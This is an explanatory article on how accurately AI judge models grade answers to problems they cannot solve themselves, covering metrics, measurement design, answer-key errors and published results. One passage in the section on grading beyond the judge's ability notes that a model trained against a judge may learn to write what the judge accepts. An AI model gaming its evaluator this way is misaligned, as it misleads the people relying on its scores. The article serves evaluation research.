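# AI judge accuracy on problems the judge cannot solve itself

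## What it means to grade a problem one cannot solve

In AI research, a judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades another model's answers. Given a question, one or two answers and written instructions, it marks an answer correct or incorrect, scores it on a scale, or chooses the better of two. Researchers turned to judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because much of what chatbots write has no single right wording, so a simple program cannot mark it. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in an early systematic study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Other papers call the judge a verifier.

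Some of what judges grade is a matter of taste, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii, but the answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong, and the judge has to know which or work it out. If the judge gets the problem wrong when it tries to solve it, it is not obvious how reliable its verdict on somebody else's answer is.

### Where judges are at work

AI judges grade models' answers to benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models. MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and WildBench all rely on such judges, as Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Labels*. The candidate answer is the answer being graded, including any reasoning shown with it.

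AI judges also supply rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can often do the scoring by comparing final numbers or running tests. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) covers medical and scientific questions, where no such program exists. Each prompt comes with a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain. The judge reads the rubric and the answer and gives a single rating, which becomes the reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on training models to predict what an AI agent will observe after it acts, combines the two approaches. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and code checks a subset of the data for strict correctness. The developers give the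 judge's part of the reward nine times the weight of the code's.

A judge can also pick which answer to return when a model samples many answers to the same question. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) runs a knockout tournament among eight answers, with a panel of judges voting on each match. *Variation in Verification* (Yefan Zhou, Xu and colleagues, September 2025) has a judge mark each of 64 answers separately and keeps only the ones it accepts.

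### Single grading, pairwise grading and reference answers

Guan and Du use a contest problem as an illustration. The task is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, with rotations and reflections counted as different. The right answer is 56. One candidate answer is 8, because it counts only the arrangements with the 7 in one fixed position and leaves out the other six positions.

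In single grading, the judge sees one candidate answer, say the 8 with its working, and decides whether it is correct. In pairwise grading, it sees the 8 and the 56 together and picks the better one. Guan and Du argue that comparison makes the task easier, because the two solutions agree almost everywhere and differ in the factor of seven that one of them omits. But when both answers are wrong, the judge still picks one of them. A judge may also favour whichever answer comes first, so Zheng and colleagues ask for each verdict twice, with the answers swapped, and count the result as a tie if the verdicts differ. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise grading mainly with collecting preferences, and single grading with cases where someone needs an absolute mark, such as feedback to students.

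With either format, the judge may get a reference answer to compare the candidate's answer against. If the prompt contains the number 56 and a sound derivation, the judge's remaining work is mostly comparison. Krumdick and colleagues test judges with a reference written by a human expert, with no reference, and with the judge's own earlier answer as the reference. In the last case, called self-reference, a judge that arrived at 8 will compare every candidate's answer with 8.

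Experts can write reference answers for the judge, but these cost money, and none exist for a problem that no one has solved. For the business and finance questions in Krumdick and colleagues' benchmark, it took about an hour to write, clean and verify each question and its expert answer.

### Measuring the solver and the judge

Solving accuracy is the share of attempts in which the judge, given only the problem, reaches the correct answer. A judge that gets the circle problem right in 16 of 64 attempts has a solving accuracy of 25% on it. Repeated attempts are needed because language models normally generate text with some randomness, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Yefan Zhou and colleagues (September 2025) use 64 attempts per problem and average over problems to score a whole test. This average doesn't show how accuracy varies between problems.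 A judge with 60% overall might solve every problem in 60% of attempts, or it might always solve 60% of the problems and never solve the rest.

The other measures concern verdicts. Suppose a judge grades 100 candidate answers, of which 60 are correct:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 24 | 40 |

Judging accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the truth: 54 + 24 = 78 out of 100, or 78%.

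The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 54 of 60, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 16 of 40, or 40%. Some papers instead give the true negative rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, which is 60% here.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers a judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

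Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would give, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means full agreement. It equals κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, p_o is 0.78. The judge accepts 70% of the answers, and 60% of all the answers are correct, so random verdicts in the same proportions would match the truth with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.52.

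Balanced accuracy and kappa are useful because plain judging accuracy depends on the share of answers that are correct. If 60 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts them all without reading them has a judging accuracy of 60%, a balanced accuracy of 50% and a kappa of 0.

All of these figures also depend on what counts as correct. Yefan Zhou and colleagues (September 2025) count a response as correct if its final answer matches the known one. Krumdick and colleagues had financial professionals mark the responses to their business and finance questions and told them to fail a response if any part of it was wrong. A response that reaches the right number through a faulty derivation passes under the first rule but fails under the second.

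### The exam marker and the puzzle checker

If a student could not answer an exam question, few people would trust that student to mark the rest of the class on it without a key. The misunderstanding that caused the failure is presumably still there, so a classmate who made the same mistake might well get full credit. If AI judges are like this student, their judging accuracy should fall towards chance on the problems they rarely solve.

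Suppose instead that the student has to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051, and gives up. A classmate has written 83 × 97. The student can check this with one multiplication, without knowing how the classmate found the factors. The gap in difficulty between finding factors and checking them becomes enormous for much larger numbers. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of RSA encryption, which relies on the difficulty of factoring. Checking a solution takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible. A filled-in sudoku is also easy to check. The checker confirms that the original clues are still in place and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once, which takes no skill at sudoku. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses the same puzzle to illustrate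 that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. If grading is like this, a judge could be reliable on problems it would never solve.

The idea is related to the P versus NP question in computer science, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trace one kind of gap between producing and checking to P versus NP, and write that for many problems finding a solution is provably harder. That is too strong for factoring or for sudoku on ever larger grids, where the evidence of difficulty is long experience and nobody has a proof. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, describes Anthropic's proof of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but the original question remains open. P versus NP also concerns how running time grows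 with the size of a problem, which is quite different from whether a particular language model can mark a particular exam question.

Checking can also be easier than solving for simpler reasons. Someone who cannot recall a name may still pick it out of a list, and Davidson and colleagues treat this difference between recall and recognition as a separate, factual kind of gap. They add an aesthetic kind, in which people recognise great prose that they could not have written. The aesthetic kind has little bearing on judging correctness, because it is hard to establish whether an aesthetic verdict is true. Some wrong answers are also easier to reject than others. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France will reject "Banana" far more easily than "London".

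Whether checking is easier than solving depends on the problem, and the examples that make checking look easy are unusual. A judge can check a pair of factors by multiplying them. If it sees only the number 56, it has to count the arrangements again, which is solving the problem. If it also sees the working, it can look for a false step, which may be easier than inventing the argument. But the candidate solution that arrived at 8 contains no false arithmetic. Its error is an omission, which the judge can notice only if it knows what should have been there.

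Wei also gives examples where checking an answer is no easier than producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. A claim that some new diet is healthy takes a moment to write and years to test.

### Three meanings of "cannot solve"

In the weakest sense, a judge "cannot solve" a problem if it failed the problem once. Krumdick and colleagues use this sense. Each model answers each question as a candidate, human experts grade that one response, and the grade decides whether the question counts as one the model could answer. This method needs only one response per question, but it is noisy. A model that solves a problem 70% of the time will still fail a single attempt 30% of the time, so a set of "unsolved" problems gathered this way includes some that the judge usually solves. A lucky guess can also put a problem among the solved.

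A stricter meaning is that the judge solves the problem in fewer than 50% of its attempts, or below another threshold the researcher chooses. Measuring this takes many attempts per problem. Such a judge may still have much of what it needs to grade answers. If it reaches the right answer in 30% of attempts and its wrong answers scatter over dozens of values, the right answer is the one it produces most often.

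The strictest definition of "cannot solve" is that the judge fails every one of many attempts. This comes closest to a student who has no idea how to solve the problem, though it depends on the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries on average has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row. After 64 straight failures, a true solving accuracy of 4% would still not be surprising.

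Whether a judge can grade problems it cannot solve may depend on what "cannot solve" means. If the judge failed each problem only once, high grading accuracy might only reflect problems it would have solved on a second try. The same accuracy on problems it failed 64 times would be much better evidence that checking is an ability separate from solving.

### Grading work beyond the judge's own ability

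The judge is often weaker than the model it grades. Guan and Du use Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5-mini to choose among answers from GPT-5.2. One reason is cost. A knockout tournament among eight answers takes seven matches, so with five judges per match and both orders of presentation, a single question requires 70 judge calls. If the answers come from the strongest model in existence, the only possible model judges are that model itself and weaker ones.

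Some answers can be checked by machine. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP came with a verification in Lean, a language in which a computer program checks each step, so people can trust the proof without finding a grader who could have come up with it. Few questions can be checked this way. One of the finance questions in Krumdick and colleagues' benchmark is about how a two-year telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts, and a grader has to know the accounting standard or be given the correct answer.

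The harm a wrong verdict does depends on how the judge is used. On a benchmark, a judge that rejects correct answers it cannot follow will penalise models that are more capable than it is. In training, giving wrong answers a high reward makes similar answers more likely, and the model may learn to write what the judge accepts. When a judge chooses among samples, the user sees only the answer it picks. The judge can solve the problem first and compare answers against its own solution, but this helps only as much as that solution is good. Whoever runs the judge usually can't tell which problems are too hard for it, because checking requires an answer key, and they are using a judge because they don't have one.

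## Measuring a judge on the problems it fails

Researchers can use problems with known answers to find out which ones a judge cannot solve and how accurately it grades answers to them. The judge solves the problems and grades the answers without seeing the answer key, and the researchers then compare its solutions and verdicts with the key.

### The procedure

The researcher first chooses problems whose answers are easy to check and which the judge will sometimes get wrong. Yefan Zhou and colleagues (September 2025) use 2,347 mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to olympiad questions, and 1,196 college-level exam questions and 901 questions in logic, reading and science. Recent problems are safer, because a judge may have been trained on older ones and reproduce answers that it could not work out. LiveBench adds new questions every month for this reason. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues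 (2024) used it and other question sets to build *JudgeBench*, a test of pairwise grading.

Next, the judge solves each problem several times, in a fresh conversation that contains no candidate answer. A candidate answer can bias the judge's reasoning towards it, so attempts made after seeing one do not show what the judge can do alone. The judge should also have the same tools and reasoning effort when it solves as when it grades. Otherwise, while grading, it may solve a problem it failed earlier. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the JudgeBench score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 70.6% to 80.9%.

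The researcher then collects correct and wrong answers for each problem. Yefan Zhou and colleagues have 15 models answer every problem 64 times. For grading, they keep eight answers per model and problem, four correct and four wrong where there are enough of each. Having both kinds for the same problem matters because if the correct answers came from easy problems and the wrong ones from hard problems, a judge could do well by accepting any answer to a question that looked easy.

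On the hardest problems, few answers are correct, and most of those come from the strongest models. Comparing a judge's accuracy on easy and hard problems can therefore become a comparison of its accuracy on answers from weak and strong models. When Yefan Zhou and colleagues compare how judges treat different models' correct answers, they keep only the problems that every model solved at least once and draw one correct answer per model. They do the same with wrong answers. If the judge is the strongest model available and fails a problem every time, a person may have to write the correct answer for it to judge.

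The judge now grades each candidate answer, preferably more than once. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models repeat their pairwise verdicts on 29 tasks, and about 14% of the verdicts changed between runs. On the median task only 4% to 6% changed, so a minority of tasks caused most of the instability. Krumdick and colleagues reduce this noise by taking the majority of five verdicts, so a single call may do worse than their figures.

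Sometimes the judge gives no usable verdict, for instance because it runs out of space while reasoning. Yefan Zhou and colleagues count this as half an acceptance. That is reasonable, but if missing verdicts occur mostly on hard problems, the judge will appear to be guessing on those problems, so the share of missing verdicts is worth reporting separately.

Finally, the researcher sorts the verdicts into four cells by whether the judge solved the problem and whether the candidate answer was correct. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) use this split in *Do Before You Judge*, a study of how solving and judging are related.

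| | Correct candidate answers | Wrong candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the judge solved | True positive rate, solved | False positive rate, solved |
| Problems the judge did not solve | True positive rate, unsolved | False positive rate, unsolved |

Each cell shows the share of its answers that the judge accepts. The bottom row matters most here, but interpreting it requires the top row for comparison. If a judge accepts half of the wrong answers to problems it can't solve, it may do so because it can't solve them, or it may accept half of all wrong answers. Some judges do badly even when they know the answer. *S2J* (2025), a paper on training models to use their solving ability when they judge, describes a small model that solved a mathematics problem but then misjudged the candidate answers after checking them only superficially.

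Yefan Zhou and colleagues instead mostly group problems by the average solving accuracy of all 15 models. This shows how well judges do on problems that are hard for models in general. But a particular judge may solve some of those problems and fail some of the easy ones, so measuring its accuracy on the problems it fails requires its own solving results.

### How many attempts, and how many problems

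If a problem counts as solved when the judge succeeds in at least half of its attempts, and the judge's true success rate on a problem is 60%, a single attempt puts that problem in the wrong group 40% of the time. With eight attempts the risk is 17%, and with the 64 that Yefan Zhou and colleagues use, it is about 4%. Misplaced problems mix the two groups, which usually makes the difference between them look smaller than it is.

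Even 64 attempts are too few to reliably classify a problem near the threshold. If the judge solves it in 32 of them, its true solving accuracy could easily be anywhere from 38% to 62%. One option is to report three groups instead of two: problems the judge never solved, problems it solved in fewer than half of the attempts, and the rest.

Having too few unsolved problems is usually a bigger worry. A judge that solves 95% of a 200-problem benchmark leaves only ten to study. Lin and colleagues ran into this with 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They scored eleven judges with F1, a measure explained below that runs from 0 to 100%. Scores ranged from 96% to 99% on the problems each judge had solved, and from 0% to 91% on the unsolved ones. The wide range on unsolved problems reflects the tiny samples more than differences between the judges. The strongest judges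 had failed so few problems that Lin and colleagues left GSM8K out of their closer analysis.

Krumdick and colleagues had more questions that the judge had failed, but their margins of error show the same imbalance. When GPT-4o graded single answers without a reference answer, the margin of error on its Cohen's kappa was 0.07 for questions it had answered correctly and 0.14 for those it had not.

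Adding candidate answers to each problem reduces the margin of error less than adding problems, because a judge that misreads a problem is likely to make similar mistakes on all its answers. For example, a judge might accept half of 160 wrong answers, eight for each of 20 problems it cannot solve. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% margin of error on the false positive rate would be about 8 percentage points. If verdicts on the same problem have a correlation of 0.5, the 160 verdicts carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the margin grows to 16 points. The researcher can account for this correlation by resampling whole problems, with all their verdicts, and measuring how much the result varies.

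### Why F1 misleads

Many papers on judges report F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct answers accepted, FP the number of wrong answers accepted, and FN the number of correct answers rejected. The number of wrong answers rejected does not appear.

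Consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, whether or not it can solve the problem. Other models tend to do well on the problems it solves, so 80% of the candidate answers there are correct. On the problems it fails, only 20% are. With 100 answers in each group, the results are:

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
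|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved problems | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 0.89 | 70% | 0.42 |
| Unsolved problems | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 0.46 | 70% | 0.23 |

F1 falls by almost half, although the judge tells correct answers from wrong ones equally well in both groups. A judge that accepted all 100 answers in the solved group without reading them would also have an F1 of 0.89, so that score is not evidence of skill.

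Lin and colleagues report a similar case. On all three benchmarks they discuss in detail, each of the eleven judges had a higher F1 on the questions it had answered correctly than on those it had answered incorrectly. When they split the data further by whether the candidate answer was correct, they traced the gap largely to the different mix of correct and wrong candidate answers and the judges' tendency to accept too many answers.

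Kappa also falls in the example, from 0.42 to 0.23, so a drop in kappa between solved and unsolved problems does not prove that the judge is less discerning on the unsolved ones. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) object to both measures for this reason. They recommend balanced accuracy or Youden's J, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The two rank judges in the same order, since balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2. In 100,000 simulated comparisons of three judges, choosing the one with the highest balanced accuracy found the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 62% for F1. The best judge was the one that most reliably ranked five models by how often they showed some behaviour.

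J also has a practical meaning. If a share x of a model's answers is correct, the judge will accept a share

y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x)

where TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. The difference between two models therefore shrinks by a factor of J. The judge in the example has a J of 0.4, so if one model gets 80% of questions right and another gets 20%, it will report 82% and 58%. A gap of 60 points becomes one of 24.

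A researcher can undo this distortion with good estimates of the two rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates them from a small set of answers with known labels and uses the same formula to test whether a model's failure rate is below a given limit. But if the judge's rates are worse on problems it can't solve, the correction only works when the labelled set has about the same proportion of such problems as the set being evaluated.

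Taking equal numbers of correct and wrong answers would also fix the F1 problem, but the hardest problems may not have enough correct answers. Reporting the rate in each cell works with any mix of the two.

### What a judge would score by chance

In single grading, a judge that ignores correctness has a balanced accuracy of 50%, but its plain judging accuracy can be higher. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a test of judges on public benchmarks, reports a judge that reached 58.1% accuracy on an unbalanced set of questions by giving the same answer every time.

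Pairwise grading avoids the problem of unequal numbers of correct and wrong answers, since each pair contains one of each. But the chance level depends on how the researcher scores the two orders of presentation. The table shows three judges whose verdicts don't depend on correctness. One picks at random each time, one always picks the answer shown first, and one has a stable preference, such as for answers with more headings, that happens to be unrelated to correctness.

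| Scoring rule | Coin flips | Always the first answer | Stable but irrelevant preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order per pair, chosen at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both orders, each verdict scored separately | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both orders, half a point if the choices conflict | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both orders, conflicting choices count as wrong | 25% | 0% | 50% |

Under the strict rule in the last row, a judge scores on a pair only if it picks the right answer in both orders. A judge that guesses at random each time does this for a quarter of the pairs. A judge that always picks the first answer never does, because swapping the order changes which answer it picks. A judge that prefers the same answer in both orders, for reasons unrelated to correctness, is right on half of the pairs.

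JudgeBench uses the strict rule, except that it also counts a judge as correct if it chooses the right answer in one order and declares a tie in the other. A judge that picked at random among the first answer, the second answer and a tie would score 33%, but Tan and colleagues compare their results with a random baseline of 50%. They say that GPT-4o with a simple prompt, which scored 50.9%, did no better than guessing, and that most of the judges trained specially for the task did much worse than guessing. One of these, PandaLM, scored 13%. A judge that chose mostly by the order of the answers would get a similar score, so this result doesn't mean that PandaLM preferred wrong answers.

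Under this rule, a judge could score 50% because it has a stable preference for something irrelevant, or because it chooses consistently on 60% of the pairs and is right on five sixths of those. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to report how often the judge's choices agree across the two orders. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025), a study of judges for questions about images, separately reports accuracy in one random order, consistency, and the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders. Consistency also has a chance level. *mimeo* (2026), a paper on turning experts' public writing into instructions for AI agents, points out that this level depends on how often the judge uses each verdict and is not 50% if the judge can declare ties.

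Other papers use the more lenient rules. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) gives each answer half a point when the judge's choices in the two orders conflict, and *JudgeSense* (2026) scores the two orders separately. In an earlier version of JudgeSense, the correct answer always came first, so a judge that always chose the first answer would have been right every time. Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) runs its baseline judge on JudgeBench in only one order, which raises the expected score for random guessing from 25% to 50%.

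Krumdick and colleagues count conflicting choices as ties and report Cohen's kappa. If the calculation treats a tie as a third verdict that the human experts never give, all three inattentive judges in the table get a kappa of 0.

### Multiple-choice questions

A model that guesses at random on a question with four options will get it right a quarter of the time. Repeated attempts expose this guessing, but they don't help if the model picks the same option each time for a bad reason. Shuffling the options between attempts at least catches a preference for a particular letter.

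A candidate answer can also be correct by luck, despite faulty reasoning. If the judge rejects it because of that reasoning, the rejection counts as an error.

Having few answer options can also push a judge below 50% balanced accuracy. Suppose a judge works out its own answer and accepts a candidate answer only if the two match. On a three-option question that it gets wrong, it rejects every correct answer. If wrong answers are evenly spread over the two wrong options, it also accepts half of the wrong answers, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. The figure would be 33% with four options, 44% with ten, and close to 50% with an open-ended answer.

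Yefan Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why their judges scored below 50% on the hardest logic and reading questions, some of which had only three options. A judge may therefore look worse on one benchmark than on another just because the first has fewer options per question.

### Errors in the answer key

The procedure depends on a correct answer key. MT-Bench, an early benchmark for chatbots, comes with reference answers written by GPT-4 for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked these answers and found that 15 were either incorrect or reached the right final answer through invalid reasoning. They rewrote and verified the references before using any of the questions.

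Even a low error rate in the answer key can badly distort this measurement, because the errors collect among the problems counted as unsolved. Suppose a set of 200 problems includes ten with a wrong key, and a judge truly solves 90% of the set. It fails about 19 of the 190 problems with a correct key. It also appears to fail the other ten, unless it happens to make the same mistake as the key. About a third of its "unsolved" problems are then errors in the key. On those problems, the judge is marked down for accepting correct answers and for rejecting wrong ones that match the key, so its accuracy on unsolved problems could look much lower than it is.

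Automatic checking adds errors of its own. A program that compares text may mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. Yefan Zhou and colleagues try several other programs when their main one does not mark a mathematics answer as correct, and then have two language models compare the answer with the key. Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini check the answers, and dropped those where it disagreed with the program. They inspected the disagreements by hand and found that formatting had caused them. For programming tasks, the key is a set of tests, which can also be wrong. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) compared the tests with the task descriptions and found two checks that the descriptions did not justify.

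When no program can check the answers, people have to. Krumdick and colleagues collected three expert opinions on each response and left out the 14% of cases where the experts reached no consensus or agreed they were unsure. Excluding these cases makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but if experts disagree most about hard questions, it also makes the test easier than the judge's actual work.

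A cheap safeguard is to have a person recheck the key for every problem on which several strong models agree on a different answer.

### The judge's own answers among the candidates

In Krumdick and colleagues' tests, judges on average accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own than when other models had written them, whatever reference answer the judges had.

A judge's preference for its own answers can distort the four cells if the same response is used to decide whether the judge solved the problem and then included among the candidate answers, as Krumdick and colleagues do. The judge's own responses then appear only as correct answers to solved problems or wrong answers to unsolved ones. A judge that favours its own work will have a higher true positive rate on the solved problems and a higher false positive rate on the unsolved ones. It will look better at judging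 problems it can solve and worse at judging problems it can't, even if solving a problem has no effect on how it grades anyone else's answers.

Conversely, a judge's difficulty with a question can be mistaken for favouritism towards its own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took pairs in which the judge's own answer was the worse one, replaced it with an equally wrong or inferior answer from another model, and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement. Across 16 models and nine datasets, uncertainty about the question accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The remaining self-preference was real but much smaller than earlier studies had suggested.

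The way candidate answers are selected can also put the model that wrote them at a disadvantage when it judges them. For JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, which makes the set especially hard for GPT-4o. They then built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, and Claude's score dropped from 64.3% on the GPT-4o pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o's score also fell slightly, from 56.6% on its own pairs to 53.9% on Claude's, so the second set was probably somewhat harder overall.

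The simplest remedy is to leave the judge's own answers out of the main results and report them separately. If the judge will have to grade its own work in practice, the swap that Roytburg and colleagues use can show how much of any leniency comes from the judge having written the answer.

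## How judges do on the problems they fail to solve

Two tests from 2024 suggested that judges do badly on hard problems. In the paper that introduced LiveBench, GPT-4 Turbo marked answers to competition mathematics problems and logic puzzles as right or wrong. On the worst task, 46% of its verdicts were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. KUDGE, a test of judges built around Korean data, included pairs of answers to graduate-level science questions from GPQA. No judge scored above 70% on these pairs.

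Judges also make errors on problems they can solve. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then misjudged the same answer. An overall score on hard problems mixes these errors with errors on problems the judge can't solve. Later studies separate the two by checking which problems the judge itself solved. Judges generally do worse on the problems they failed, but the size of the drop varies a lot, and some judges stay well above chance.

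### Expert-graded questions in finance and reasoning

The most direct comparison comes from a study by Krumdick and colleagues, published in March 2025 and revised in April 2026. Six models each answered 200 questions, 160 on business and finance and 40 on mathematics and reasoning from MT-Bench. Experts gave a clear grade to 1,036 of the 1,200 responses, and the researchers used these 1,036 for single grading. They also built 604 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect response from different models.

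Five of the six models then served as judges. The sixth, Gemma 2 2B, did not produce verdicts in the required format consistently enough. The judges could reason before giving a verdict. By the experts' grades, GPT-4o had solved 139 of the 200 questions, and the weakest judge, Yi 1.5 34B, had solved 84.

The table shows Cohen's kappa between each judge and the experts when the judge had no reference answer.

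| Judge | Pairwise, solved | Pairwise, unsolved | Single, solved | Single, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.09 | 0.46 ± 0.07 | 0.16 ± 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 ± 0.03 | 0.39 ± 0.06 | 0.61 ± 0.08 | 0.13 ± 0.06 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 ± 0.07 | −0.08 ± 0.09 | 0.48 ± 0.09 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 ± 0.05 | 0.21 ± 0.07 | 0.31 ± 0.11 | 0.08 ± 0.07 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 ± 0.12 | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 0.23 ± 0.11 | 0.18 ± 0.09 |

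In pairwise grading, Phi-4's agreement with the experts fell to chance on the questions it got wrong. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B lost about half or more of their agreement on the questions they got wrong, but stayed clearly above chance.

To see what these values mean, suppose the judge picks the right answer in a share c of pairs, picks the wrong one in a share w, and gives conflicting verdicts in the two orders, which count as ties, in a share t. If ties count as a third verdict and the right answer comes first in half of the pairs, then

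κ = (c − w) / (1 + t)

Without ties, GPT-4o's 0.78 would mean it chose the right answer in 89% of pairs, and its 0.30 would mean 65%. With ties in 20% of pairs, 0.30 would mean 58% right and 22% wrong. For comparison, a simple program called METEOR reached 0.28 over all 604 pairs. METEOR has no understanding of finance, but it had the expert's answer and scored each response by its word overlap with that answer.

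Judges did worse at single grading. On questions they had failed to solve, their kappas ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, and which judges beat chance depended on the wording of the prompt. Their verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" carried very little information with either prompt that Krumdick and colleagues tested. With the rephrased prompt, Yi dropped from 0.18 to 0.05 (± 0.06), which is indistinguishable from chance, GPT-4o dropped from 0.16 to 0.10 (± 0.14), and Phi-4 rose from 0.03 to 0.08 (± 0.06).

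Part of the drop in kappa for single grading may come from the smaller share of correct answers to the unsolved questions, which lowers kappa even if the judges are just as discerning. That share is fixed in the pairwise columns, so they are better evidence that the judges became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

When the judges had an expert's answer as a reference, their pairwise kappas on the questions they had failed ranged from 0.56 to 0.92, so unclear questions or erratic grading by the experts can't explain the low values either.

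Judges may do worse on questions they fail because they can't solve them, or because those questions are harder for any judge to grade. Krumdick and colleagues report one comparison that helps separate these explanations. They pooled all five judges but kept only the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, which removes many of the hardest ones. Without a reference, kappa was 0.56 (± 0.08) where the judge had solved the question and 0.22 (± 0.09) where it had not. The comparison is still imperfect, because GPT-4o is one of the better judges and, having solved all of these questions, it contributes only to the 0.56. But the gap is large enough to suggest that general difficulty is not the whole explanation.

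The split is also rough, since whether a question counts as solved depends on a single, strictly graded response. Agreement could be lower than the table shows on questions the judge truly cannot solve.

Judges that solved a question did not always judge it well. Yi's pairwise kappa on questions it had solved was 0.31, about the same as GPT-4o's on questions it had failed. Going by these averages, GPT-4o would be no worse than Yi at judging a question that only Yi can answer.

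All five judges are models from 2024. Krumdick and colleagues say they chose models of different sizes and from different developers, rather than the newest ones, because each added model needs another round of expert grading.

### When one of the two answers is the judge's own

Krumdick and colleagues mention no rule that keeps a judge's own responses out of the pairs it grades. If judges did grade their own responses, a preference for their own work could widen the gap between solved and unsolved questions in the pairwise results.

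A sizable share of the pairs include the judge's own wrong response. Suppose the judge failed a question and two of the other five models got it right. Pairing each of the two correct responses with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and two of those (25%) include the judge's response. The share is 20% if one other model was right and 33% if three were.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how strongly 11 judges favour their own wrong answers on mathematics (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Each pair contained the judge's own answer and one from another model. When the judge was wrong and the other model right, Qwen2.5 72B, the most accurate solver of the 11, still preferred its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. On these two benchmarks, better solvers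 preferred their own answers more often on the problems they got wrong.

A judge that can't solve a problem may find any plausible wrong answer convincing, so voting for its own wrong answer may not reflect a preference for its own work. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model's wrong answer in place of the judge's. Subtracting the resulting change in votes from the original figure gives the judge's error rate on problems it failed when neither answer is its own. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

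| Judge | MATH500: own / other's | MMLU: own / other's | MBPP+: own / other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48% / 50% | 54% / 51% | 50% / 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% / 40% | 53% / 43% | 45% / 38% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54% / 34% | 62% / 43% | 26% / 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% / 25% | 65% / 42% | 39% / 30% |

In each cell, the first number is the average probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over a correct one, and the second is the same for another model's wrong answer. The smallest judge was guessing throughout. The other three usually did better than guessing when the wrong answer came from another model, but by no more than 8 percentage points on MMLU. The judges gave their verdicts without writing out any reasoning first.

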